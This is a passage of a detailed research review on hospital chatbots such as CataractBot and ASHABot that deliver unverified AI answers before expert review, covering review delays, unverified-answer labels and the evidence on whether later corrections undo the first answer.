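Ramjee and colleagues report that users in the pilot waited a mean of 191 minutes to hear from an expert when the answer was edited and 151 minutes when it was approved, so the users who most needed to hear from an expert waited 40 minutes longer. In the longer trial, the difference was only about three minutes (163 against 159) and could easily have been due to chance. The longer trial is the better guide because it had almost six times as many messages.

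Both trials' figures understate the wait. They measure the time until the expert responded, but some users in the pilot would ask a question, put the phone away and look at it again when they were free. The averages also can't include answers that no expert reviewed, because those have no review time.

Sankara's experts were fast compared with the nurse-midwives behind ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers. In a 2024 trial in Rajasthan, Ramjee and colleagues found that individual nurse-midwives took an average of 31 hours to respond to a question the chatbot could not answer, and that a consensus reply took an average of 59 hours to reach the health worker. Only 19 of the 264 clinical questions that ASHABot passed on received a consensus reply. By then the health workers had usually found an answer elsewhere, and they often overlooked the reply. ASHABot had given them only an "I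 don't know" response, so they had no unverified answer from it to act on while they waited, but the delay shows how long a review gap can become when reviewers have other jobs and nobody in particular has to reply.

### Answers that stayed unresolved

In CataractBot's longer trial, 149 of the 1,797 answers sent for review (8.3%) were never resolved. Experts gave no verdict on 131 of them. They marked the other 18 as wrong or incomplete but never typed a correction, despite the reminders.

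Most of the unresolved answers were logistical. Sachdeva and colleagues' percentages work out to 133 unresolved logistical answers, a quarter of all logistical answers, and 16 unresolved medical answers, about one in 80. Doctors had marked eight of those 16 "No" but had not corrected them, so the users who had asked were still waiting for a correction.

A user whose answer gets no verdict can't tell whether the reviewer is slow or absent. The question mark on the answer looks the same after a week as it does after five minutes, and the design includes no notice that the review has lapsed.

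The logistical backlog built up mostly on the day before surgery, when users sent 38% of their logistical questions, many of them about the next day's schedule. Answers to these questions are useful only for a short time. If an attendant asks at 5 pm when to bring the patient in and nobody responds that evening, the question appears on the coordinators' 8 am list on the day of the operation, when the patient may already be at the hospital.

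The hospital was also supposed to phone each attendant the day before surgery to confirm the time, which makes this less alarming than it looks. Some of the 133 users must have got their answer from that call, and a coordinator who had just spoken to the family had little reason to reply to the chatbot as well. The medical questions had no such backup, but doctors left very few unresolved.

### What users did while they waited

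Many users had questions that were not urgent, and they were content to wait. Pilot participants told the interviewer they understood that the doctors were busy, and a few hardly noticed the delay because they were getting on with their day. One attendant reasoned that a hospital with a doctor always on call for messages would not need a chatbot.

One attendant, whose patient needed eye drops every two hours, had a question that could not wait. Suppose the question was whether the drops go in both eyes or only in the one having surgery, which came up in the longer trial. The attendant would have to decide before the next dose, and more than half of medical questions had no expert response even after three hours. A late correction would still help with the remaining doses, but it would not help a patient who asked whether they could drink coffee before surgery and had already drunk it.

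Users with urgent questions sometimes checked the unverified answer on Google, and those who got an "I don't know" also asked friends and family. Four participants who usually relied on Google saved CataractBot for questions on which they wanted a doctor's view, such as when to resume *anulom vilom*, a yoga breathing exercise. For them, the first answer mostly confirmed that their question had been received.

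Five other participants relied on CataractBot alone and asked it 57 questions in total. They knew nobody who had had cataract surgery and were not used to looking things up online. Until an expert reviewed an answer, they had nothing to compare it with, so an error would have been harder for them to notice than for the participants who checked Google.

Other users asked again. In the longer trial, one attendant typed "When do I need to come to the hospital?" and then tapped nine of the chatbot's suggested questions, including one about the inpatient department's telephone number. Sachdeva and colleagues found this pattern typical of the day before surgery. CataractBot had no access to the schedule, so asking again was unlikely to help, and each new question added to the coordinators' queue.

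A false alarm can also leave a user worrying until an expert reviews the answer. Ramjee and colleagues do not report how long it took to correct CataractBot's needless warning to the attendant about coughing on the day of surgery. At the average speed, the attendant would have waited more than two and a half hours for the correction.

Most of this evidence comes from interviews with 22 of the pilot's 31 patient-attendant pairs on the day of surgery and with ten one week later. It shows what some people did, but not how many did it.

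The trials also did not record whether anyone acted on a wrong answer before the correction came. An example from ASHABot shows how easily this could happen. A health worker at a crowded vaccination session gave two babies each other's vaccines. She asked the chatbot what to do, and it replied that she could give the missed vaccines the following month. She told the researchers that she was relieved, and that she would otherwise have kept going back to the children's homes to check on them. ASHABot sends nurse-midwives only the questions it can't answer, so none of them would have reviewed this reply. The advice may have been sound, but she acted on it by not making those visits, and a log of messages would not show that.

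### How often would users act first?

A simple model gives a rough idea of how often a user would act before the review arrives. Let R be the mean review time and A be the mean time until the user acts. Assume that the two times are independent, so a user in a hurry gets neither a faster nor a slower review. Assume also that both times are exponentially distributed, which means that a review that hasn't arrived yet has the same chance of arriving in the next minute however long the user has waited, and that the same holds for the user's action.

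In any minute, the chance that the user acts is then about 1/A, and the chance that the review arrives is about 1/R. The chance that the action comes first is its share of the two added together:

(1/A) ÷ (1/A + 1/R) = R / (R + A)

If the average time to review, R, is 160 minutes, a user who takes ten minutes on average to act has a 94% chance of acting before the review. The chance is 57% for a user who takes two hours on average and 10% for one who takes a day.

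The exponential assumption does not quite fit CataractBot. It implies that 32% of reviews would take longer than three hours, but 52% of medical questions went to a second doctor at that point. A cruder pattern fits better: doctors review 48% of answers after 18 minutes and the other 52% after 289 minutes. This matches the mean and standard deviation of review times in the trial, as well as the share of questions sent to a second doctor. The table shows that using this pattern instead makes little difference to the results.

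| Mean time until the user acts | Chance of acting first, exponential reviews | Chance of acting first, two-speed reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 94% | 92% |
| 2 hours | 57% | 54% |
| 1 day | 10% | 10% |

The assumption about when users act matters more, because some actions happen at a fixed time. If a patient plans to wash their hair in 24 hours, the exponential model gives about a one in 8,000 chance that the review will take longer than that. The 10% in the table comes from people who act much sooner than their group's average. For an action fixed a day ahead, the main risk is that no expert ever completes the review, which happened with about one in 80 medical answers.

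It is also doubtful that users act independently of the review, because those who see the question mark may wait for the tick. If half of them always did, the 57% would fall to about 29%. But if corrections took as long as in the pilot (191 minutes), the 57% would rise to 61%. Users who don't look at their phones when the correction arrives are also at risk for longer.

Despite these uncertainties, the model can help estimate how fast reviews would have to be. If users act after two hours on average, experts would need a mean review time of about 13 minutes to cut the chance of a user acting before the review to 10%. If users act after ten minutes on average, the mean review time would have to be about one minute, which would require something close to the live supervision in AMIE's Boston trial. Reminders and a second doctor won't bring a busy surgical department close to that speed.

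The model does not estimate harm. Doctors in the longer trial rejected 112 medical answers that contained some information. If every user who received one had acted on it, after two hours on average, about 64 would have acted before the correction. The number who followed bad advice was probably much smaller, because many questions call for no action, such as how long swelling lasts, and most of the rejected answers were incomplete rather than false.

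No study has measured how many users acted on an answer that an expert later corrected, but a poll could easily provide an estimate. ASHABot attached a one-question poll to a fifth of its answers to find out whether they were helpful. CataractBot could attach a similar poll to each correction to find out whether the user had already followed the earlier advice. Some people would not reply and others would misremember, but even a rough count would be better than a guess.

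General surveys of chatbot users are a poor guide to what patients do before a correction arrives. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) asked 153 frequent users whether they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, and 67% agreed that they did. Those who trusted the chatbot more were no less likely to say they double-checked. But 70% of the respondents were students, 56% were under 25, and about three-quarters came from computing or engineering, whereas the average patient in CataractBot's longer trial was 64 and had an operation coming up. The survey also asked about chatbots in general, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are.

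### Do patients want information that nobody has reviewed?

Much larger studies have examined a similar situation, in which patients open a test result on a hospital's website or app before their doctor has looked at it. Since April 2021, a US federal rule has required hospitals to release nearly all results electronically as soon as they are available. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville made the change in January 2021. *Association of Immediate Release of Test Results to Patients* (Steitz, Sulieman and colleagues, 2021) examined the kinds of results that Vanderbilt used to hold back for a day or more. Patients were the first to see 10% of these results before the change and 40% after it.

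Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, surveyed 8,139 people at four US medical centres. Almost 96% wanted their results immediately, even if no clinician had reviewed them, and the share was just as high among people whose latest results were not normal. But fewer than one in five of those invited took part. The respondents had all already chosen to look at results online, and they were mostly white and well educated.

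The preference for fast results is a little weaker when a hospital asks patients to choose. A Dutch teaching hospital let patients set the delay and warned them that they might see a result before speaking to anyone. Hulter, Langendoen and colleagues (2023), in *Patients' choices regarding online access to laboratory, radiology and pathology test results*, analysed the settings of 4,592 patients. For blood and urine tests, 77% chose the shortest delay on offer, one day, and 20% chose a week. These choices deserve more weight than survey answers because they were real decisions, and they suggest that a sizeable minority will accept a delay if offered one.

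Relatively few people become more worried after seeing a result. In the 2023 survey, 7.5% did overall, including 16.5% of those with results that were not normal and 5.0% of those with normal ones. The exact split is uncertain because the paper's counts for the two groups add up to more than the number of people surveyed. Suresh, Steitz and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results*, surveyed 13,898 Vanderbilt patients in late 2025 and checked their records to confirm that they had seen their results. Only 4.6% felt more anxious afterwards. Increased anxiety was more likely after a test that could diagnose cancer, but not clearly more likely after an abnormal result. About 88% planned to look at future results immediately, as did nearly 80% of those whose anxiety had increased.

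The same patients found waiting for the result harder than knowing it. Looking back, 28% said they had been at least somewhat anxious before they saw it. This supports sending an answer before the doctor reviews it, since patients can also worry when they have no answer. But an early answer may only shorten the worry, because a CataractBot user who gets an unverified answer is still waiting for the doctor's verdict.

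People who are waiting also tend to keep checking. Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated Access to Patient Portal While Awaiting Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging*, used Vanderbilt's access logs to count how often patients opened their list of results and found nothing new. Patients did this at least once for 26% of the results they eventually read. They messaged a clinician within a day of reading 21% of those results, compared with 14% of the results they had not checked for beforehand. The attendant who tapped nine questions in a row behaved similarly.

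A test result is usually a correct measurement without an explanation, whereas a chatbot's answer is an explanation that may be wrong. Unlike a cholesterol reading, an answer about hair-washing also includes instructions. These studies are therefore good evidence that patients want information early and can mostly cope with it, but they can't show whether patients would want early advice if they knew that doctors later rejected one answer in ten.

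Patients who get information early may also not understand it. In a 2024 national survey of 6,045 American adults with recent test results, 58% had seen results before hearing from a clinician (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026, *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*). Of these, 66% said they understood the results well, but the share was only 53% among those least comfortable with technology. A chatbot that answers plainly in the patient's own language could be easier to understand than a laboratory report alone, though it may also make a wrong answer easier to follow.

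Some patients would prefer to hear serious news from a person. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which caregivers of children with cancer wanted the child's own doctor to tell them about abnormal results. Yet only 28% of patients in Richwine and colleagues' survey remembered being asked whether they wanted to see results before their clinician could discuss them.

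A chatbot could easily ask the equivalent question. Sankara's coordinators already recorded each user's preferred language on a form, which could also record whether the user wanted unverified answers immediately or only answers an expert had checked. Users could change the setting later, but most probably wouldn't. Over about six months, only 43 of the 4,592 Dutch patients changed theirs, mostly to a shorter delay.

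## Do people notice and understand an "unverified" label?

Patients can only decide how far to rely on an unverified answer if they know it is unverified. CataractBot marks unverified answers with a question mark, which a tick or cross later replaces. All three are WhatsApp reactions, emojis on the lower edge of the message. Ramjee and colleagues describe no written warning in the answer itself.

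The same symbols have slightly different meanings on the doctors' phones. There, a question mark means that the question still needs a response, and a green tick means that the doctor has nothing more to do. A doctor who passes a question to a coordinator gets a green tick straight away, although nobody has verified the answer yet. A doctor and a patient may therefore mean different things by "the green tick".

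### What users made of the icons

A researcher at the hospital asked participants in the pilot to send a trial question, then explained the icons and the review process after the answer arrived. Participants found the icons self-explanatory, although Ramjee and colleagues had expected them to be too complex for some people. One attendant said he had not explained the symbols to his father, who told him, "Doctor verified... the tick mark came". Another participant described being "in the question mark zone" until the tick appeared.

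These two users clearly understood the system, but perhaps not because of the icons. The father could have learned what the tick meant from the researcher or from the written notice of approval. According to Ramjee and colleagues, the tick would have been "unnoticeable" without that notice. No such notice draws attention to the question mark, though it does appear on a new message, which the user is probably reading. The interviews cover the tick in much more detail than the question mark, even though the question mark is what should protect users while they wait for the expert's review.

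In the longer trial, patient coordinators briefly explained the icons during busy appointments. Sachdeva and colleagues call the training inconsistent and suggest that it may help explain why 232 of the 550 people who signed up never sent a message. They did not measure whether the other 318 understood the icons. Patients at a hospital that adopts a similar chatbot will probably get this kind of introduction rather than the pilot's.

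Neither trial compared the question mark with a different label or with no label. The pilot's interviews are also weak evidence that people understood the icons, because the interviewer was the researcher who had explained the icons to them, and people are often polite about something the interviewer has just taught them.

A trial could easily include a proper test of whether users understand the label. It would show a random half of users the question mark and the other half a written sentence, then ask after the first answer, "Has a doctor read this answer yet?" If 70% of the first group and 85% of the second answered correctly, a trial with about 120 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The longer trial had enough users for this.

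### How the icons can mislead

CataractBot ran on Sankara's verified business account, so WhatsApp displayed a green tick beside the hospital's name. That tick shows that the messages really come from the hospital. But it looks much like the tick for a verified answer, and it is on the screen from the start, even when no doctor has read the answers below it. A patient who half remembers being told that a green tick means "checked by a doctor" could mistake it for that sign. WhatsApp adds to the confusion by also putting ticks on the messages that users send, to show that they have arrived.

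Ramjee and colleagues don't report that anyone confused the two green ticks, but they don't report asking about it either. Six participants said they trusted the chatbot because they trusted the hospital. That trust is a sensible reason to believe that the chatbot draws on the hospital's documents, but not that someone has checked a particular answer. The hospital can't redesign WhatsApp's badge, so it would do better to change its own mark, for example by writing "Checked by a doctor" on verified answers.

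In the pilot, 18 of the 49 users also addressed the chatbot as "Doctor", "Sir" or "Ma'am" or otherwise treated it as a person, in 39 of the 343 messages. The share of such messages was almost the same in the longer trial, at 11%. Much of this was probably good manners, since users of Indian languages would normally include honorifics. Four participants, however, understood that doctors would see their messages and used the chatbot to reach them directly, with requests such as "Dr. Give me a call?"

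More worryingly, two patients with limited literacy chatted as though a person were replying, and one told the chatbot what time the family would leave home for the operation. A patient who believes the doctor is typing the answers is unlikely to take a question mark to mean that the doctor hasn't read them. The patient might think the doctor is unsure or is waiting for a reply.

Users who only listen to an answer may miss the emoji label. A user who sends a voice message gets a written answer and an audio recording of the same text, but Ramjee and colleagues describe no spoken equivalent of the emoji. Patients sent 26 of the pilot's 43 voice messages, 18 of them after surgery, when the hospital had advised them to limit their screen time. Many of these patients also had difficulty reading, so the people who listen to their answers are among those least likely to look for a small symbol.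 Voice messages made up only about 5% of the total in the longer trial, but adding a recorded sentence to the start of each spoken answer would take very little effort.

When someone passes an answer on, the recipient may also not learn about the icon. One attendant in the pilot asked the questions and told the patient what the chatbot had said, and other users shared its advice with people who were having the same operation. Someone who repeats advice about hair-washing in conversation is unlikely to mention a question mark. People might be more likely to repeat a written warning at the start of the answer.

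### Do labels change what people do?

A good label would make people more careful with wrong answers without putting them off right ones. Testing this means measuring how often people follow right and wrong answers. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) measured this with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan. Each worker looked at four mocked-up chatbot exchanges and said whether she would follow the advice, which was wrong about half the time.

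Some questions had a clear official answer, such as when to give a baby a particular vaccine. The workers said they would follow 84.7% of the correct answers to these questions and 58.7% of the incorrect ones. Other questions were harder because the official advice clashed with local circumstances, such as when a family refuses to let a woman give birth in hospital. The workers said they would follow about 85% of the correct answers to these and 62% of the incorrect ones.

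The researchers also varied the chatbot's name, picture and tone while keeping the advice the same. One version gave plain facts, a second reported what most health workers in the area do, a third told a story about a colleague, and a fourth spoke for the state health department. The table combines the easy and hard questions, and its counts are calculated from the percentages Wadhwa and colleagues report.

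| How the chatbot presented its advice | Correct answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| What most local colleagues do | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| A colleague's story | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| The health department's guidelines | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The workers liked the colleague's story best, preferring it in 53 of 61 comparisons, compared with 11 of 61 for the health department's version. But they would have followed nearly all of the story's mistakes. One worker said she "didn't stop to think" when the friendly version confirmed something she did every day. Another said the official style made her slow down and compare the answer with what she knew, which is how she spotted the error.

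A hospital's voice may not make patients more careful. The workers had an average of 15 years' experience and had trained on the government's guidelines, so they could recognize a false statement about those guidelines. A cataract patient has no such training, and if the hospital's account gives the wrong date for washing hair, the official tone may well make the patient more likely to believe it. The numbers in the table are also small, and the workers were judging screenshots, with no real patient waiting. Still, the versions differed so much that a designer should worry about a chatbot's name and tone at least as much as about the icon under its answers.

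Other experiments have kept the advice the same and changed only its stated source. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, used questions from an online medical service and answers from GPT-3, a model that is now very old. Four physicians rated the answers for accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people who did not know the source of each answer rated how trustworthy it was on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.26 for accurate AI answers, 4.06 for inaccurate ones and 3.85 for answers that real doctors had written. (The difference between the last two could have been due to chance.)

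Another 100 people then rated answers that were randomly labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with help from an AI. People trusted accurate AI answers more when they were labeled as a doctor's. For inaccurate answers, Shekar and colleagues found no significant effect of the label. This is discouraging, since those are the answers that need a warning. But with only about 33 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The participants were also only imagining themselves as patients. Some of the "inaccurate" answers may have been merely doubtful, because an answer counted as inaccurate if most of the physicians' ratings were "maybe" or worse.

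*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two studies with a much larger sample, 2,280 people in total. Everyone read the same four answers, which ChatGPT had drafted and a physician had edited and checked. The label named the author as a physician, an AI, or both. In the first study, people rated the advice as more reliable when the label named only a physician, by 0.28 standard deviations compared with the AI label. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the physician label would give the higher rating about 58% of the time. In the second study, any mention of AI also made people less willing to follow the advice, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

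Labels can slightly change how people see medical advice. In this study the change did not make anyone safer, because all of the advice was sound and the people who trusted it less were wrong to do so. The study can't show whether a label helps people tell good advice from bad.

Reis and colleagues also found that people rated advice from an AI and a physician together as no more reliable than advice from an AI alone. This seems to conflict with the CataractBot pilot, where participants said that the doctor's check made them trust an answer. The results possibly differ because Sankara's patients had met the surgeon who would be checking, while people in the experiment were reading about a doctor they knew nothing about. CataractBot's users also watched an answer go from unverified to verified, so they could see what the doctor had contributed. Attitudes to AI may also have changed since the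 experiment.

The second study by Reis and colleagues is one of the few to measure how many people take in a label. At the end, the researchers asked participants who had written the advice, and 137 of the 1,367 who finished the survey (10%) chose the wrong source. Some were probably rushing through for the payment. But the label was in plain words and the task was short, so patients who have just had eye surgery may also miss a warning given only as an emoji.

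A more recent experiment suggests that people pay at least as much attention to whether advice sounds right as to who gave it. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults advice attributed to a human nurse, a specialized "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale of credibility, the nurse's advice averaged 3.53, the AI nurse's 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21. Advice that matched common expectations averaged 3.46, and advice that went against them averaged 3.12, although both kinds were accurate. Participants also rated, on a four-point scale, whether the patient should take the advice. Expectations made a difference of 0.28 points to that rating, and a human source made a difference of about 0.15.

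A cataract patient therefore has little reason to doubt an answer that allows hair-washing after three days, even when it is labelled unverified, because it sounds reasonable. The label may also work less well for people who distrust doctors. Landrum and colleagues found that these people tended to rate the AI nurse as slightly more competent than others did, so they might not mind that a doctor has yet to check an answer.

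The labels in these experiments identified the supposed author of the advice. None indicated that a doctor would check it later, which is the main thing a patient needs to know when review happens after delivery. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about CataractBot's question mark or a written disclaimer used instead.

### When only some answers carry a label

Research on news headlines suggests that if a hospital puts warnings only on answers that seem risky, or only on those a doctor has found to be wrong, the remaining answers could look more reliable than they are. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines had a tag saying that fact-checkers disputed them. Compared with participants who saw no tags, this group believed the tagged headlines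 somewhat less and the untagged headlines, including the false ones, somewhat more. The researchers call this increase the implied truth effect, in which people take the absence of a warning as a sign that someone has checked the claim and found it to be true.

This can be a perfectly logical inference. Suppose that 900 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are right and that it marks only the ones that doctors have found to be wrong. A patient who thinks that doctors have already checked half of the answers would expect them to have caught 50 of the 100 wrong ones. That leaves 950 unmarked answers, of which 900 are right, so the chance that an unmarked answer is right goes up from 90% to about 95%. In general, if *p* is the share of answers that are right and *c* is the share that doctors have checked without making mistakes, the chance that an unmarked answer is right is

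*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

Unmarked answers can mislead patients who overestimate how much checking is done. If doctors audited one answer in twenty, they would catch only about 5 of the 100 wrong answers. An unmarked answer would then have a 90.5% chance of being right, barely higher than before the audit, but the patient would still think the chance was 95%.

Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy in a second experiment, in which 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing on social media. When false headlines had a "FALSE" tag and the rest had none, people became more willing to share the untagged ones. When some true headlines also had a "TRUE" tag, this effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, because people could tell that nobody had checked the untagged headlines.

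CataractBot marks every answer to a medical or logistical question, so a missing mark should never suggest approval. The risk is greater when a chatbot sends only some of its answers to experts. If community health workers know that nurse-midwives answer some of the questions they send to ASHABot, they may assume that a nurse-midwife has also looked at the others. This is an extrapolation from an online survey in which Americans judged political headlines, and the effect could be smaller or larger among people asking about their own health.

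If every answer is marked, people may stop noticing the mark. Doctors rejected very few of the medical answers containing information, so most users in the longer trial probably never saw a doctor reject one. After seeing a few question marks turn into ticks, users might reasonably conclude that the question mark meant very little. The trials did not test this, but they could have checked whether users acted sooner on their fourth answer than on their first.

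### What the label should say

Besides any legally required wording, a patient with an unverified answer needs to know who still has to check it, when they will, and what not to do until then. A label for an answer about hair-washing could read: "A computer wrote this answer. No doctor has checked it yet. A doctor should reply by 10 am tomorrow. Do not wash your hair before then." This label is about 135 characters long, while CataractBot allows 700 for an answer.

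The label's first two sentences are for people who think the doctor is typing, or who have seen the green tick on the hospital's account. "No doctor" is better than "your surgeon" because a second doctor may do the review, but it would be wrong for logistical questions, which go to a coordinator. This is the best-studied part of the label, since Shekar, Reis, Landrum and their colleagues all tested statements about the source of advice. But they found small effects, and none of them compared a sentence with an icon.

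A hospital may be reluctant to be so blunt about its use of AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 1,276 adults, participants rated their trust in a physician at 3.88 on average when AI was not mentioned, and between 3.61 and 3.66 when the physician used it. They were also less willing to make an appointment with a physician who used AI. The drop in trust is modest, and a hospital that hides the source of its answers risks losing more trust when a patient finds out.

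The expected review time has to be accurate. "Within three hours" would have been wrong for more than half of the medical questions in the longer trial. The software could instead use the hospital's past response times, adjusted for the time of day, to estimate when nearly all reviews are complete. For a question that arrives at 8 pm, that would probably be the next morning. If that time passes without a review, the chatbot should send a new message saying that the review is late and giving a number to call. Ramjee and colleagues describe no such estimate in CataractBot, and the experiments on source labels did not include one, so its effect on what patients do is unknown.

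The instruction about what not to do is the hardest part of the label to write, because waiting is not always safe. A patient can put off washing their hair with little risk, but a general warning not to act on unverified answers could lead a patient with a question about eye drops to miss a dose. For that patient, the label should include instructions to keep following the written prescription and to phone the hospital if the prescription is unclear. For severe pain, it should include an instruction to phone at once.

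Hospital staff should write these instructions in advance, because any that the language model wrote would be unverified too. They would not need many at first, since about a quarter of all messages in the longer trial concerned medication, preparing for the operation, or what to do and avoid after it. Staff could also translate and record the instructions once in each language, which would avoid machine translation and give people who listen to their answers the same warning as people who read them. Neither CataractBot trial tested such instructions. A study could use Wadhwa and colleagues' method to compare how many right and wrong answers patients would follow with and without the instructions.

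The label should go at the top of the answer, because WhatsApp shows only the first part of an earlier message when quoting it. One of Sankara's doctors asked the team to put the patient's question first in messages to doctors for the same reason. However, CataractBot's approval notice quotes the original answer, so the patient would see "No doctor has checked it yet" next to the notice that a doctor has approved it. To avoid this, the notice would have to repeat the approved answer in full, without the warning.

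## Does a later correction undo the first answer?

A correction can protect a patient only if the patient sees it, believes it over the first answer, and still has time to act differently. Suppose patients act on an answer after two hours on average. With CataractBot's usual delay, the simple model of the review gap gives about a 43% chance that the correction arrives before they act. If 90% of those patients open it in time, and 80% of those follow it, the correction changes the actions of about 31% of all patients (0.43 × 0.9 × 0.8). The 90% and 80% are only illustrative, but better wording can achieve little by itself, because even if every patient read and followed the correction, it would come too late for 57% of them.

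The patient may not see the correction, because CataractBot sends it to the phone that asked the question. In the pilot, 12 of the 31 patients had no smartphone or no WhatsApp, according to Ramjee and colleagues, so a relative used the chatbot for them. If the relative passes on the first answer and later reads the correction at work, the patient at home still has the old advice. Other people may also have it. One attendant planned to use the chatbot for two acquaintances about to have the same operation.

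CataractBot at least sends a new message when an expert rejects an answer, so the user's phone can alert them. But Ramjee and colleagues describe no check that anyone has opened it. WhatsApp can usually show a business whether a customer has read a message, and a hospital could use this to find unread corrections.

### Why people keep using a corrected claim

People can read a correction, remember it and still reason as if the first claim were true. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. The classic experiment is in Johnson and Seifert (1994), *Sources of the continued influence effect*. American students read a booklet of short messages about a warehouse fire that might have started with a short circuit in a closet. Some read that the closet had contained carelessly stored flammable materials, and later read that it had been empty. The others read from the start that it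 was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the students who had read about the flammable materials used them more often to explain the fire.

*I know It's false* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions about the fire, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which relied on the false claim. Those who had read the claim and its correction gave the answers based on the false claim an average of 21.7 points out of 60, compared with 15.8 for those who had never read it. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 in the original experiment. A randomly chosen person from the first group would give those answers more points than a randomly chosen person from the second about 69% of the time. With so few participants, the true effect could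 be anything from very small to very large.

The effect does not always appear. Laurent and colleagues describe an earlier online version by Connor Desai and Reimers in which both groups referred to the flammable materials equally often. But the comparison group had also read about paint and gas cylinders, in a message saying the closet had not contained them. Everyone had to spend at least ten seconds on each message, which may have helped them absorb the correction.

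One explanation is that people remember both the claim and the correction, but the correction doesn't always come to mind when they need it. The flammable materials also explained the fire, and learning that the closet was empty left people without an explanation. Johnson and Seifert found that the false claim had less influence when they gave students another explanation for the fire.

CataractBot's corrections usually include a replacement. A patient who reads "two weeks" has a new date to use instead of "10 days", and so doesn't need to fall back on the old advice. In the longer trial, however, 18 answers were marked with a red cross and given no replacement. A user who sees only the cross knows that something is wrong with the answer but has nothing from the chatbot to replace it.

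### How much of the first claim survives?

On average, a false claim seems to have little effect once it has been corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that a small effect remained after a correction, with a correlation of 0.05, or roughly 0.1 standard deviations. About 53% of the time, a person who had read the claim and the correction would lean further towards the claim than someone who had read neither. If there were no effect, this would be 50%.

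Another meta-analysis, by Chan and Albarracin, seemed much less encouraging. It concluded that corrections of false claims about science were "on average, not successful", with an effect of 0.11 standard deviations that could have been due to chance. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this figure combined two different things: how far a correction reduced belief and how much of the false belief remained.

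Suppose a patient is 20% sure that washing their hair after three days is safe. The chatbot's answer raises this to 60%, and the doctor's correction lowers it to 40%. The correction has removed 20 points of false belief and left 20 in place. Counting the points removed as +20 and the points left as −20 gives an average of zero, although the correction undid half of the chatbot's effect. In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) compares this to averaging the weight a dieter lost with the weight they had hoped to lose but didn't.

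Chan and Albarracin (2025) write in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that they never suggested corrections had no effect. They designed the combined figure to test whether the correction outweighed what was left of the false belief. Measured separately, the reduction in belief was 0.39 standard deviations. They also found signs that researchers who study corrections tend not to publish the ones that fail, while researchers who study persistent beliefs tend not to publish cases where little persists. Published studies of both kinds may therefore exaggerate the effects they measure.

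Simmons calculates a somewhat larger reduction, 0.48, but warns against quoting either part as a general fact because the studies differ so much. That warning applies even more to a hospital chatbot, which none of these analyses was designed to study. They are good evidence that a correction usually helps without fully removing the first claim's influence, but they can't show what share of patients would still wash their hair too early.

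### Does the timing of the correction matter?

Johnson and Seifert found that an immediate correction worked no better than one that came later in the booklet. However, Walter and Tukachinsky found across many studies that corrections were less effective after a delay. The results may differ because the delay in the booklet lasted only as long as it took to read a few more messages. A CataractBot user typically has hours to make plans based on the first answer.

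Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original mistake, which favours CataractBot because it sends both messages from the same account. But corrections worked less well when the mistake came from a credible source, such as a hospital, or when people had encountered it several times. A CataractBot user who gets impatient and asks the same question again could receive the same wrong answer twice before the doctor replies.

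In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) asked 2,683 people to rate the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false news headlines on a scale from 1 to 4. One group saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, another saw the tag alongside the headline, and a third saw it just after rating the headline. A comparison group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

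Tags shown after the headline worked best, reducing mistakes a week later by 25.3%. Tags shown alongside it reduced them by 8.6%. Tags shown before it made little difference, with mistakes rising by 6.6% in one experiment and falling by 5.7% in the other. Brashier and colleagues had reasoned that if people refused to change their minds, a warning in advance should work best, because people would not yet have made up their minds. Since it worked worst, they suspect the main problem is that people forget the correction.

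Much of the advantage of tagging headlines after people read them came from true headlines. For false ones, a tag shown afterwards lowered belief by 0.12 points and a tag shown alongside lowered it by 0.08, a difference that could have been due to chance. A "true" tag shown after reading is like CataractBot's green tick. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people remember a late confirmation than that a late correction beats an early warning.

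The experiment also does not show that answering first is better than waiting for the doctor. Everyone in it saw the false headlines, and Brashier and colleagues write that ideally people would not see them at all, since even one exposure makes a false headline seem truer.

The results apply only in part to a doctor's correction. In the study, "after" meant seconds later, whereas CataractBot's users waited more than two and a half hours on average. Brashier and colleagues suggest that a longer delay might help, because delayed feedback sometimes improves learning. That could be true of memory, but remembering the correction well doesn't help a patient who has already acted. The participants also weren't making decisions about their own health. The one-week test is relevant to advice about hair-washing, which a patient has to remember for days, but has little relevance to advice about whether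 to drink coffee the next morning.

### Is a doctor's correction easier to believe?

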